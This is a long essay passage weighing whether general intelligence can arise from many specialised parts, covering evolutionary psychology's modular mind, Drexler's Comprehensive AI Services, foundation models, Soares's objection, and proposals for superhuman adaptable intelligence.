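A mind without any knowledge of a problem has to consider every possible course of action, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an animal has 10 options at each of 10 steps and can check a million sequences every second. Checking all 10¹⁰ sequences takes just under three hours. With 15 steps there are 10¹⁵ sequences, and the search takes about 32 years.

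Even a little knowledge can greatly shorten the search. An animal that could rule out eight of the ten options at each of the 15 steps would have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sequences left, and could check them in about a thirtieth of a second. Cosmides and Tooby call such built-in knowledge a crib sheet. Babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns more than towards scrambled versions, and young infants seem surprised when one solid object appears to pass through another. Cosmides and Tooby compare a mind with crib sheets to an expert and one without them to a novice. The comparison also suggests a limitation, since experts' skill tends to stay within their own field.

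Some ways of shortening a search work in any field. If the 15 steps fall into three independent groups of five, and the animal can tell when it has each group right, it needs to check only 3 × 10⁵ sequences, which takes less than a third of a second. The same method works for building a hut or planning a hunt. Cosmides and Tooby could answer that the animal must still know where to divide the problem and how to recognise success in each part. The size of the full search shows that a mind needs some knowledge, but not that each kind of knowledge needs its own mechanism.

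#### What Cosmides and Tooby concede

Cosmides and Tooby allow that some mechanisms may be domain-general, but claim that these could not have produced useful behaviour unless embedded among specialised ones. In the 1998 reply, they expect the mind to be a mixture of the two, and mention that they have themselves proposed a fairly general mechanism that makes many kinds of judgement based on how often things happen. Ermer and colleagues also think the mind probably contains several fairly general programs, which need specialised ones to work with.

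These concessions bring the two sides closer together. The argument is effective against the view that the mind is a blank slate that learns everything from experience. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky's account of general intelligence, which already allows for many specialised parts and built-in knowledge. The two sides still disagree about how much of the mind's ability comes from its general parts, and no calculation about evolution can settle that.

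### Detecting cheats

Cosmides and Tooby also tested for a particular module. The habit of trading favours could not evolve unless people could recognise those who take a benefit and give nothing back, because cheats would otherwise prosper. They therefore predicted that people would have a special ability to detect cheats, separate from their ability to reason logically.

They used the Wason selection task, which asks people what they need to check to find out whether something breaks a rule. Suppose an astrologer claims that anyone born under the sign of Leo is brave. To test this, you need to check Leos, to see whether they are brave, and cowards, to see whether any are Leos. Fewer than 10% of people realise this. Many want to check brave people instead, which is pointless, because the astrologer never claimed that only Leos are brave.

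Suppose instead that the rule is that children who eat the cookies must first make their beds. The logic is the same, but most people see at once that they should check the children who are eating cookies and those who have not made their beds. On rules like this, 70% to 90% of people answer correctly. They also do well when the rule is unfamiliar, such as a rule that only people with a tattoo on their face may eat cassava root.

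These results are hard to explain if people apply one set of logical rules to every subject. People might instead have a broader skill for reasoning about permissions and duties that includes spotting cheats. Cosmides and Tooby report that their experiments ruled this out, and that people who could spot cheats failed to spot violations of the same agreements when no cheating was involved. Some opponents were not persuaded. The philosopher John Collins considered the idea of a module for cheats silly, although his own view of the mind includes several modules.

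Even if the module exists, it explains only the easy version of the task. A few people also solve the astrologer's version, and anyone can follow the explanation above. Cosmides and Tooby think people lack the general circuits for some logical operations, which would explain why the task is hard but not how people learn the answer.

### One reasoner with a library

The philosopher Richard Samuels accepted that people have a great deal of specialised knowledge, but proposed a library model in which a general reasoner consults separate bodies of knowledge about different subjects, much as one reader can use both a cookery book and a road atlas. Massive modularity instead holds that the mind has separate mechanisms for reasoning about different subjects.

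Samuels argued that the evolutionary arguments do not favour specialised modules over a library of specialised knowledge used by general-purpose mechanisms. Such a library can contain different standards of error for sex and for helping relatives, facts that nobody could discover in one lifetime, and advice on which options to ignore, so it meets most of the requirements that a blank slate fails. Cosmides and Tooby's wording is compatible with something like this, because they allow specialised mechanisms to have either special procedures or special knowledge to work on.

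The strongest point in favour of separate mechanisms is probably efficiency. Cosmides and Tooby observe that knowledge about one subject can be misleading in another. Thinking about beliefs and desires is useful for understanding a person, but not a falling rock. They conclude that two mechanisms do better than one in such cases. A general reasoner would have to find the relevant stored knowledge each time, and some processes, such as seeing, are so fast and so unlike deliberate thought that a specialised circuit seems more plausible. For slower kinds of reasoning, a general reasoner that draws on stored knowledge about each subject remains a serious alternative.

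### Getting a problem to the right module

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, did much to popularise the idea of mental modules with a 1983 book. Fodor's modules handled perception and language, and their defining feature was that each could use only its own store of information. For example, in one visual illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions still look unequal after you have measured them, so what you know does not seem to reach the part of the mind that judges length.

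Fodor never thought the whole mind worked this way. In 2000 he published *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, a reply to Pinker's *How the Mind Works*. In *Fodor Encapsulated*, a review of Fodor's book, Collins (2001) singles out an argument about how problems reach the right module.

Sound reaches the mechanisms for hearing through the ears, but a module for detecting cheats has no such organ. Suppose a neighbour asks for some of your meat today and promises you fish next week. This could be a trade, a threat, a joke or the beginning of a courtship, and something must decide which it is before the right module can start work. Whatever decides has to deal with all four possibilities, so it is more general than any of the modules it serves. If it is also a collection of modules, something else must choose among those, and so on without end. The mind, like a bundle of tools, needs a router, and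 the router seems to need much of the generality that the modules were supposed to replace.

One reply is that the senses determine which mechanism handles an input. Collins suggests that seeing a face could activate the mechanism for understanding other minds, which would explain why people attribute elaborate plans to their dogs. Ermer and colleagues propose other cues, such as an object that moves by itself. But cheating has no particular look or sound by which the senses could identify it.

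The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett suggested in 2005 that modules might work like enzymes, which float among many molecules and act only on those that fit. Every module could then have access to the same information, and the right one would respond without a router, which avoids the endless series of routers. Each module must still detect the problems it handles, even subtle ones, and something must determine what happens when two modules respond at once or none does.

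Ermer and colleagues reject Fodor's definition of a module. They count any mechanism organised to do a particular job as a module, even if it shares information freely with others. This makes massive modularity easier to defend, but also less distinctive. A mechanism whose job was to combine information from every field would count as a module, yet it would closely resemble the general capacity that the theory was meant to do without. Cosmides and Tooby already accept that the mind needs circuits to integrate what its modules produce.

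#### Any belief might matter

Fodor's other objection concerns reasoning to the best explanation, which means choosing the most convincing of several possible explanations. Nobody can tell in advance which facts will be relevant. For instance, tree rings from about 775 show a sudden rise in radioactive carbon, which most researchers attribute to a burst of particles from the sun. A module limited to facts about plants would never have made the connection, and neither would one limited to facts about the sky.

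Whether a belief is relevant depends on how it fits with everything else a person believes. Fodor thought this was a problem for every existing theory of how the mind computes, because a computation responds only to the form of the symbols it processes. Collins compares this to a vending machine, which responds to a coin's size and weight but not to what makes the coin worth fifty pence. Fodor concluded that researchers understood some parts of the mind fairly well and had no idea how the rest worked.

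Cosmides and Tooby's argument about search partly answers this objection. No one could compare each new idea with everything they know, and people often miss connections that seem obvious later. People may be able to draw on any belief in principle but consider only a few in practice. A theory of modules still has to explain how those few beliefs can come from such distant fields.

### Problems that evolution never met

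People also solve problems that no ancestor faced, and the psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald make this the centre of their case for general mechanisms. Natural selection can build a specialised mechanism only for a problem that recurs over many generations, so solving a new problem requires another kind of mechanism. In *Evolution of Domain-Generality*, they accept that a mind that started as a blank slate would have no way to tell which problems to solve and would face too many possible actions to consider. They propose that evolved needs and feelings, such as hunger, give people their goals, while general mechanisms, such as working memory and reasoning by analogy, help them find new ways to reach those goals.

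Cosmides and Tooby regard new abilities as side effects. People can surf because their ancestors needed good balance to walk on two legs. Activities such as chess and programming probably draw on a mix of mechanisms, which would explain why most people are not very good at them. They consider it irrelevant that a general problem solver could solve new problems, since only past problems could shape the mind.

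That may be a good reason to leave future problems out of an account of how the mind evolved, but they still matter to what the mind can do, and so to whether it is general. Surfing is also a convenient example because it is so close to walking, whereas algebra has no such obvious basis in an older skill. People can also face new problems regularly. If the climate, the food supply and the neighbours keep changing, people who learn quickly will do better in generation after generation, and natural selection can favour quick learning like any other ability.

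### The hand and other comparisons

Some researchers compare the mind to a human hand instead of a Swiss Army knife. Shea reports that the biologist Eva Jablonka proposed this comparison at a conference, arguing that the hand is complex and highly adapted, but not to any single task. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, quoted in Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS*, adds that a hand can strip the spines from fruit and express subtle emotions in Thai dance.

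The hand also has specialised parts, since a thumb cannot replace a finger. But most of them are used in most of what the hand does, whereas a Swiss Army knife's scissors stay folded away when someone uses it to open a bottle. On this comparison, learning a new skill is more like learning a new grip than adding a blade. Shea also describes the hand as partly shaped by other hands, because people develop many abilities through teaching and imitation.

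The evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban criticises this thinking in the blog post *Special Issue of Philosophical Transactions*. He points out that knives also do jobs their designers never thought of, such as freeing the jammed battery cover of a phone. In his view, comparing the mind to a hand leaves out the main idea of the knife comparison, which is that a knife bundles different working parts together. He also objects that evolutionary psychologists have always given experience an important role, so much of the supposedly new thinking was not new.

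The archaeologist Steven Mithen prefers to compare the mind to a cathedral whose chapels were once separate and later became connected. According to The Independent's *IT'S ALL IN THE MIND*, Mithen does not object to modules but thinks that modern humans are special because they can carry information between fields. The article cites the knife comparison itself as evidence, since a mind made of separate blades could hardly have connected its knowledge of tools with its knowledge of minds.

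*A Lego Model of the Modularity of the Mind* proposes that people combine a small set of basic operations in different ways for different purposes. An apparent module for one kind of problem may then be a combination that people use often. The operations would be general, even though each combination had a particular use.

### Evidence from other animals

If animals use the same mental machinery for many purposes, species that are good at one kind of problem should tend to be good at others. A species could instead excel at one kind and be poor at the rest if each ability depends on its own module.

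Reader and colleagues tested this in their 2011 study of 62 primate species. From published reports, they counted how often each species had invented new behaviour, learned from others, used tools, extracted hidden food and deceived other animals. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, even after the researchers allowed for other factors that might explain this. Species with higher combined scores also tended to have larger brains and to do better on learning tasks in captivity. High scores evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. The researchers concluded that the results did not support massive modularity in primates.

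The pattern fits the hand better, but separate modules could also produce it. A species with a larger brain might have more room for all of them, or a demanding way of life might require several at once. Published reports also record what observers have seen animals do, which is only an indirect measure of what the animals can do.

New Caledonian crows provide some evidence that minds consist of specialised mechanisms. In the wild they make tools from twigs and leaves, and in experiments they have solved difficult physical problems. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2015) gave them a task in which two birds had to pull the two ends of a string at the same time to bring food within reach. If only one bird pulled, the string slipped out and the food stayed out of reach. The crows soon managed to pull together, but they apparently drew on earlier experience and showed no understanding that they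 needed a partner. The researchers concluded that an animal can understand how objects affect one another without understanding cooperation.

We would expect this result if minds were made of separate modules, though it comes from one species and one kind of task. The crows may also have been able to learn about partners but had too little reason or opportunity to do so. The spear and sword example raised the same difficulty, because two skills could share mechanisms even though training in one did not improve the other.

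## The view that enough specialists add up to general intelligence

A bundle of specialists might be a general intelligence even if no part of it is general. In one version of this view, size alone is enough, because a large enough collection covers nearly everything anyone wants done. Another version adds systems that build new specialists when new kinds of tasks turn up. Neither version depends on which modules evolution gave the human mind, because engineers can build specialists of any kind.

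### More with less

The argument that a large enough collection of specialists is generally intelligent began as a reply to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which argues that no number of separate skills amounts to intelligence. A pocket calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or change one to do something new. A gifted mathematician is often rather poor at calculating, yet can explain more and more with a few basic ideas. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less". A "vast assemblage of diverse calculators" can only do "more with more", because each new kind of problem needs another routine.

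Their main example is the inverse square law. Suppose a lamp shines equally in all directions. At a distance *r*, its light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*r*², so each square metre receives 1/(4π*r*²) of the total. A page gets a quarter of the light at twice the distance and a ninth at three times the distance. Gravity, the force between electric charges and the intensity of a sound in open air all weaken in the same way. Someone who understands the lamp needs to learn only a little more to understand the others. A collection of calculators would have a separate routine for each, and nothing in it would show that they were related.

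Ideas like this are also quick to pass on. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Both species learned by trial and error to tell which set applied, and similar patterns of activity formed in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. But people who heard an explanation formed the pattern in minutes, without the laborious training.

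Krakauer and colleagues accept that brute force can always do the job of an elegant method, and that some problems may have no elegant method. They expect LLMs to be extremely useful for such problems, but in September 2025 they saw no proof that LLMs were intelligent in their sense. AI models have since solved long-open problems in mathematics, the field from which Krakauer and colleagues drew their example. By their definition, solving these problems is not enough to show intelligence, which depends on how few ideas a model needs. A proof that adapted an idea from a distant field would be better evidence of intelligence than one that checked a million cases.

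### An archipelago of experts

Kilov replies that this standard would disqualify most human thinking. Kilov accepts that people sometimes find a principle that unites several fields, such as the inverse square law. Much more often, they recognise a familiar kind of problem and apply a learned routine. Experts look flexible because they have met so many variations that problems that seem new to an onlooker are familiar to them. If that counts as intelligence in people, it should count in machines too. AGI might then be an archipelago, with millions of islands of skill and only "tenuous bridges" between them. One module would diagnose eye diseases, another would read legal documents, and no common principle would unite them.

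Part of the evidence comes from experiments on analogy. In 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, so the general sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. The psychologists then asked the participants how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, given that a ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

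With a hint to use the story, all participants in one experiment solved the tumour problem, and 76% in another found at least part of the solution. Without a hint, only 3 of 15 solved it in an experiment that presented the story as a memory test, and perhaps only one of those had noticed the analogy unprompted. In another experiment without hints, 35% to 43% succeeded.

Either side could cite these numbers. The hint contained no information about tumours or armies, so people who succeeded with it already had what they needed to apply the story's idea to the tumour problem. They had not realised that the story was relevant, so their difficulty was in choosing the tool rather than using it. Kilov's explanation is that people need knowledge of a subject to recognise what kind of problem they are facing.

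People can recognise an analogy and still fail to apply it. In 1991, Laura Novick and Holyoak taught students to solve a problem about arranging garden plants, then gave them problems about a marching band and packets of cookies that had the same mathematical structure. In a problem of this kind, a band might have one member left over whether it marches in rows of 4, 6 or 10. The smallest number that 4, 6 and 10 all divide is 60, so the band must have one more member than a multiple of 60, such as 61 or 121. Even when the experimenters told students exactly which numbers in the two problems corresponded, only 50% to 68% succeeded.

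Kilov also collects studies of experts who had to work slightly outside their usual field or under unfamiliar conditions.

| Experts | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | Using a simulator of keyhole surgery | Experience of real operations did not predict their scores, but practice on that simulator did |
| Radiologists | Finding Waldo in crowded pictures | They did no better than other people |
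| Neurologists | Diagnosing heart patients | They did poorly |
| Chess experts | Remembering randomly placed pieces | They lost most of their usual advantage |
| Bridge players | Playing under arbitrarily changed rules | The better the player, the harder it was to adapt |
| Accountants | Applying a tax law that replaced an old one | Experts struggled more than novices |

Two of the other studies on Kilov's list had mixed results. In a 2008 study by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, chess players who had got used to a familiar kind of solution overlooked a better one, but the effect was weaker in stronger players and weakest in the very best. In a 2007 trial by Jason Park and colleagues, surgical trainees' scores on a simulator were a poor guide to their performance with patients. Yet trainees who had practised on the simulator did better with patients than those who had not, so some skill carried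 over.

Scientific discovery looks like a harder case for Kilov, because some scientists seem to find one unifying idea after another. Kilov suggests that they produce many ideas without knowing which will work, keep the best, and are sometimes lucky. Studies of scientific careers have found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Luck can also look like talent. Kilov estimates that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens the argument, since luck alone would produce many more apparent geniuses. But luck cannot explain how scientists come up with ideas worth testing, or how they recognise a good one.

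### What poor transfer shows about learning

The evidence suggests that finished skills are often narrow, but it shows less about how people acquire them. Someone who became a radiologist could have gone to law school and learned a different narrow skill. Most of the studies tested experts on an unfamiliar task straight away, without measuring how quickly they would have learned it. A neurologist who does badly with heart patients today might still become a heart specialist much sooner than an accountant would.

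The results for bridge players and accountants are more relevant to learning, because in both cases old habits made new rules harder to follow. They show that expertise can interfere with learning, at least when the new task closely resembles the old one, but not that the players had learned bridge by a method that works only for bridge.

By Kilov's argument from consistency, if a doctor's skill at reading scans is intelligent, then a program with the same skill arguably is too. But people are called general mainly because one person can learn a great many skills, including skills for jobs that did not exist when they were born. A collection of specialised programs can reproduce the results of that learning, but it can't learn a new job itself, so an engineer has to add the skills.

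Combinations make the problem worse. Suppose an archipelago has a million modules, and a task needs three of them in the right order. There are 10¹⁸ possible sequences of three, far too many to store a separate module for each useful one. Descartes made a similar point when he doubted that a machine could have enough organs for every situation in life. Unless the archipelago has something that can work out new combinations, it can handle only the ones that somebody foresaw. Kilov could answer that people often fail at new combinations too, and that most requests are for familiar things. A large enough archipelago would then be very useful, and general in the sense that it can do many things, even though it couldn't learn them.

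### Services that build services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an American engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a collection of AI services that can grow, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. In a summary on LessWrong, Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system that performs a task within fixed limits on what it delivers, what it uses and how long it takes. For example, a translation program may need to know a great deal about history and chemistry to translate well, but it stops when it finishes the translation.

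The argument has five steps:

1. People want AI to perform tasks, so each task can have a service that performs it.
2. A broad service can use narrower ones. A service that designs aircraft might use one that simulates airflow and another that checks costs.
3. Creating a new service is also a task. Its parts include interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building and testing the system, and upgrading it in response to complaints.
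4. AI can gradually take over these parts, as it can other human work.
5. When a request arrives that no service covers, the collection can create a service that does.

The collection could therefore come to handle any task, although no single service handles them all. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition the collection is generally intelligent because some of its services create other services, regardless of how many specialists it starts with.

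Drexler separates two usual meanings of intelligence. We call a child intelligent because of how well they learn, and an expert because of what they can do. We would not think a brilliant engineer stupid if a drug stopped them from forming new memories. Learning and ability normally go together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing more. The festival's translator, for example, would not need to know how to build translators. Other services could collect the mistakes it made with thousands of users and produce a better version.

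The same process could improve the services that build other services. If one service finds a faster way to train neural networks, developers can use it to train the next generation of services. AI could then improve very quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

#### Finding the right service

A collection this large needs a very good router to send each task to the right service. Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a floor tile. A gap between tiles represents a kind of task that no service can do yet. A second layer, beneath the first, contains services that build services. They cover much larger regions but are slower and more expensive to use, so a task reaches them only if it falls through a gap.

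Neural networks already use spaces like this. They represent a sentence, a picture or a product as a list of numbers called a vector, and often compare two vectors by the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for language and the second for chess. A spectator's question in Polish about a chess position might be (3, 4), the translator (5, 0) and the chess engine (0, 5). The question has a similarity of 0.6 to the translator and 0.8 to the engine, so the router would pick the engine. Real systems use many more numbers. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and that the Chinese company Alibaba uses to recommend products.

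In the example, finding the closest match is not enough, because someone must translate the question before the engine can use it. Drexler therefore includes services that coordinate others. The router also relies on the step that turns the request into numbers. If that step misrepresents the request, the router will search the wrong part of the space, however fast it is. Fodor raised the difficulty that something must recognise a problem before the right mental module can start, and the same difficulty now arises at this step.

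If it worked, Drexler's collection could do much of what the festival's four tools could not. No existing tool covers the question about the size of the hall, so that question would go to a service that could build or find what was needed, instead of to the least unsuitable tool. The order for the pairing program would go to that service too. In 2019, Drexler still expected people to supply the more fundamental ideas for some time, such as new kinds of network design and new ways of defining a task.

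### Whether one system would do better

Drexler argues for specialists on the same grounds usually given for dividing labour. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, so different people can learn them at the same time, and merging the daily work would bring little benefit. In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander saw no reason to combine Google Translate and AlphaGo into one AI that both translates and plays Go.

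The AI researcher Richard Ngo was sceptical of this view, arguing in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. For example, writing a critique of Drexler's theory meant keeping an overall impression of it in mind, revising that impression while writing, and drawing on a wide range of other knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the theory while another wrote the essay, since much of the understanding happened during the writing.

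Humans also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once, in a single system. That system would be even better if it could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person, because nobody would have to retrain it for each one. Ngo thought it would then be the kind of AGI that Drexler considered unnecessary, and no longer a service.

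Shah added that in computer vision and language processing, a network trained on a whole task had generally ended up beating a system that people had divided into parts. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but thought that a single system would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. In Ngo's version of this argument, the best system might still have many modules, but training would shape them, and people might not be able to say what each one did. Drexler himself mentions a translation network from 2017 whose managing component sent pieces of sentences to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them those roles.

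#### Foundation models

LLMs soon became a test of these arguments. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early LLM, a month after Drexler's report. Such models became known as foundation models because developers train a single model on a very broad range of data and then adapt it to many tasks.

In June 2023, Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that this had changed the picture. Drexler's report had given Barnett the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, which is wasteful when training is expensive. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion on adapting it to each task. For *n* tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are

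1,000*n* and 999 + *n*.

In an invented example, a specialised model and a general model cost the same for one task. For a hundred tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion and the general model costs about $1.1 trillion. The difference shows why developers who want to automate many tasks would start with a general model.

Barnett still expected some specialisation, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A company might use a compact model for translation and a very broad one to do a chief executive's work. But many of these specialists would be modified copies of the same few foundation models, so they would share general training rather than being built separately for each job.

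In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler concedes that LLMs turned out very different from anything he had expected, but maintains that the abstract model in his 2019 report fits reality "quite well". That is defensible, because the report allowed for broad services as well as narrow ones, and a foundation model can count as a very broad service or as part of the process for making other services. But if one service can cover translation, programming and legal advice, the theory no longer helps much in deciding whether general intelligence comes from many specialists or from one general system.

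#### How big the pieces have to be

The economist Robin Hanson thought the critics were really arguing about how "lumpy" tasks are. A lump is a set of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several could. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) compares this with a firm's choice between making something and buying it. A firm tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its other work, or what it can't easily specify in a contract. A bakery may buy its flour but develop its own recipes. Where neither reason applies, smaller firms are usually more efficient.

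Ngo's essay would be a lump by this test, because the understanding and the writing needed constant coordination, but translation and Go would not be. Hanson expected most lumps to be fairly small, and recalled that Marx and Engels had wrongly predicted that a few giant firms would dominate capitalism. He also noted that even the best learning systems of 2019 had plenty of internal structure, and expected systems with a much wider scope to need more.

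Since then, one lump has turned out to be very large. A single model can now translate, program, summarise and answer questions about thousands of subjects, which few people would have guessed from the separate products of 2019. Hanson may still be right about structure, since a single model can contain many specialised parts, but buyers now get these abilities together.

### Soares's dilemma

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, put another objection to Drexler. He expected that splitting intelligence into services would either leave out what matters most about intelligence or produce a service general enough to raise the whole alignment problem by itself.

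If any service in the collection is a general intelligence, it is most likely the one that builds the others. To produce the festival's pairing program, it has to understand what the council wants, know something about tournaments, write a program and check whether the pairings are right. If it can do this only for chess tournaments, the collection won't be able to adapt when the council asks for something else. If it can do this for any request, it already seems to be a general intelligence that uses the other services as tools.

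A discussion under Shah's summary gives a harder example, a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. Shah had suggested the service, and the commenter Wei Dai asked how anyone would build it, since there are few past cases to learn from and a new technology may not resemble them. A narrow system could easily miss consequences that nobody had seen before. A general reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah said he could not really explain how to build the service, but he thought it was possible because AI had been taking on increasingly complex tasks.

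One of Drexler's two possible answers is to accept that some services will be extremely intelligent, which his theory has always allowed, and to rely on limiting their tasks. That addresses Soares's worry about safety, but Drexler would have to give up the claim that general intelligence can come from narrow parts alone.

The other answer is to divide the builder into specialists as well. One service could interpret requests, another could propose designs, others could train and test the result, and rivals could look for faults. Drexler describes the ability to develop services as a pool of functions rather than a thing in its own right, and compares broad AI systems to organisations, which can do what no individual could. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because every member of an organisation can learn new things. When a bank closes its branches, a cashier can retrain to investigate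 fraud. Organisations are evidence that general learners achieve more when they specialise, but not that systems unable to learn anything new would become general if enough of them worked together.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is a better example of a builder that is not itself intelligent. It has produced excellent systems for Go and proteins without understanding anything about either. But as Ruthenis pointed out in the argument about language models, people choose its data and decide what counts as an error. Soares's dilemma is therefore less serious for tasks with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, such as pairing chess players, than for tasks like Wei Dai's, where much of the job is working out what success would mean.

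### Societies of specialists in 2026

The idea of assembling specialists persists in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, in which Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small language models, each expert in one field. A medical model, for example, would learn from training examples generated from a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the relationships between them. To assess a new drug, a coordinating model would split the question into parts, send them to the legal and biochemical models, and combine the answers. Running only the models needed for each question would save energy, and an organisation could replace one model without retraining the rest.

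Belova and colleagues think that adding more experts and improving the coordinator could gradually bring such a society closer to "the breadth of AGI". Their coordinator, however, is itself a small general-purpose language model. It must interpret a question well enough to divide it and detect when the experts' answers conflict. Soares could reasonably say that the system's generality lies in the coordinator. The coordinator might still need much less knowledge than the experts, just as a good editor can commission articles on subjects they could not write about. The proposal also relies on people to notice when a field needs a new expert.

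Drexler, too, still defends his approach. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which appeared by January 2026, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and argues that AI has moved in the direction he expected, with multi-component systems now dominant and their coordination a central problem. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an article he sent to subscribers in November 2025, argues that people expect AI to have drives of its own because every intelligence they have known evolved. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one independent agent.

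The move to systems with many components is only partial evidence that specialists add up to general intelligence, because the components may not be specialists. Drexler himself describes models copied across machines into thousands of roles. If the same general model plans, writes and checks, the system divides its labour, but the copy in each role could have done the other jobs.

### Which of the four abilities each version supplies

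| Ability | A very large collection | A collection that builds services |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Only if someone adds a router | Yes, by matching tasks to services |
| Combining tools | Only in ways its builders foresaw | Yes, if the coordinating services are good enough |
| Making a new tool to order | No | Yes, most easily when success is easy to measure |
| Deciding which new tool to make | No | Services can make suggestions, but people choose |

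Kilov says little about how an archipelago would send each problem to the right island, which would be a substantial task with millions of islands. Still, an archipelago that large could hide its missing abilities for a long time. If nearly every request resembled an earlier one, users would rarely discover that it could not make anything new.

Drexler's entry in the last row is less than a yes because his services respond to human demand. They do include consulting services that would propose new products and discuss them with people. One of these might have warned the village council about the last bus and offered to write the program that checked for stranded players. To do so unprompted, it would have needed to connect facts about chess with facts about buses. That requires something close to the broad understanding of the world that Ngo expected any service combining the others to need.

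## The view that no intelligence is general

Goldfeder and colleagues think that nothing has general intelligence, including people, so AI researchers should stop aiming for it. One of the group is Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. LeCun objects to calling either humans or machines general, but in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every field.

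### Human blind spots

Evolution prepared people to survive in the physical world. They find walking easy and chess hard, yet engineers had far more trouble building machines that walk than machines that play chess. This mismatch, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that people judge a task's difficulty by how well evolution prepared them for it.

The best chess programs are far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest player of all time, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is not objectively good at chess, and only seems good because people compare him with other people, who are all bad at it. Before chess programs existed, nobody could have known how weak human play was. There may be many other tasks at which people are just as bad without realising it.

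The example shows that human ability is uneven, which counts against human generality, but it is weaker evidence about whether people can learn many different things. Carlsen learned a game that none of his distant ancestors needed, and other people wrote the programs that beat him. Humans cannot find their way by echo as bats do, but they have invented sonar. People have far fewer blind spots if the tools they make count as part of their ability.

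### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for AI research to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and find that most definitions of AGI fail at least one of these requirements. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is not achievable, because their range includes every environment a computer could simulate, and no finite system could do well in all of them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, but this is an inconsistent standard for general intelligence if adults are not general. OpenAI's definition is not measurable, because it depends on an ever-growing list of tasks.

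The complaint about inconsistency concerns only the name. Anyone who wants AI to match a well-educated adult could call the goal "human-level AI", which LeCun thinks is what most people mean by AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the name matters, because people who think humans are general may aim only to imitate them and neglect useful tasks that humans cannot do.

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, but leave the definition of "useful" to others. Someone also has to choose the tasks for the test. If one system learns games faster and another learns languages faster, which one ranks higher overall depends on how many of each the test includes.

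To build such a system, Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by predicting missing parts of it. They also want the system to have a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action. LeCun explains that a system with a world model can plan in a new situation by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Babies build such a model when they repeatedly drop toys from a high chair and watch them fall.

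The SAI that Goldfeder and colleagues propose is mainly a learner that acquires skills, unlike a bundle of narrow systems, whose skills are already finished. It has the powerful ability to learn that Yudkowsky regards as general intelligence, and they deny only that this ability is general. Yudkowsky's account does not require unlimited generality either, since he accepts that no mind could reverse a secure hash.

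They do expect the learner to produce specialists. Their slogan is that folding proteins and folding laundry should be jobs for two different AIs. A system with a fixed amount of energy will do better at one task if it uses all of it on that task. If it divides the energy equally among *n* tasks, each gets 1/*n* of the total, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

That calculation assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the others. Barnett assumed the opposite in the foundation model example, that nearly all the work of learning a task is shared. In practice, training a network on several tasks sometimes improves its performance on each and sometimes worsens it, an effect researchers call negative transfer. Proteins and laundry probably have little in common, but translation and legal advice have a lot.

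### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a version of it in 1996, and a small example shows why it is true.

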